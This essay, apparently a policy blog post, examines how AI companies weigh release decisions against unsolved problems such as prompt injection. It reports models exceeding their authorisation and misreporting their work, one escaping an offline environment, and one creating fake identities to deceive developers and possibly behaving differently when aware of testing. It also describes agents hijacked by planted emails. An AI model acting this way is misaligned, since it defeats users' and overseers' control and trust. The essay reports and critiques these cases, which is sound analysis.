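OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September, which suggests that companies have not simply learned that they can ship products with unsolved problems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

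| Case | Unsolved problem | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing agents, from 2025 | Strangers' text can hijack the agent | Released them with safeguards and warnings |
| OpenAI's most advanced training, September 2026 | A model escaped its offline environment | Paused for 11 days, then resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | Withheld it from the public |

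To the user, GPT-6.1 Astra's failure looks a lot like a hijacking, since in both cases the agent does something the user never authorised. One reason to treat the two differently is that this failure involved no attacker. A model that oversteps by itself can do so on any task, whereas prompt injection requires the agent to encounter malicious instructions. The expected harm from overstepping could therefore easily be higher than from injection, even if each mistake were less serious.

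OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less deceptive, instead of GPT-6.1 Astra. No such alternative exists for prompt injection, since every company's agents are vulnerable to it. Perhaps companies withhold a model when it does worse than its predecessor, but come to treat a flaw that all models share as normal. That would be close to what Vaughan described, because the last accepted product becomes the standard for the next one.

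GPT-6 Astra, the accepted product, stayed on sale despite problems of its own. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real targets.

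Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back the newer model just before its annual developer event, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But he objects to a private company making the decision at all. Rivals may not show the same restraint, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of what its tests found. That objection applies equally to browsing agents, where companies choose the tests and decide what result is good enough.

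Anthropic has also withheld a model, offering Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. Resistance to prompt injection can't have been the deciding factor. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, Mythos Preview was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, which the company sold widely. Anthropic presumably restricted Mythos because it worried more about what the model could do than about prompt injection.

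### Do safety frameworks set a limit for injection?

Large AI companies publish frameworks that set out which risks require extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks of severe harm. Models with "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development. The thresholds cover biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

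OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It has no separate tier for prompt injection either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers injection in about two pages of its robustness chapter, while the Preparedness Framework assessments are in a different chapter. OpenAI therefore tests for injection but does not appear to have set an attack success rate that would automatically stop a release.

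There is a sensible reason to leave prompt injection out of these frameworks, which cover severe harm. Hijacking an agent while it shops doesn't cause harm that severe. However, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and Jain described a bar for "safety and alignment" rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI could set a similar bar for prompt injection.

Companies can abandon safety thresholds they have published. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came after Anthropic had released its browsing agent to all paying customers, which fits the argument from precedent, but the condition about competitors suggests that competitive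 pressure was the more likely cause.

Leaving prompt injection out of the frameworks also weakens the protections they do require. When a company restricts a dangerous model to approved customers, it assumes that only those customers will direct it. If an approved customer's agent reads an email planted by an attacker and follows the instructions in it, the attacker can use a model that the company would not have sold them.
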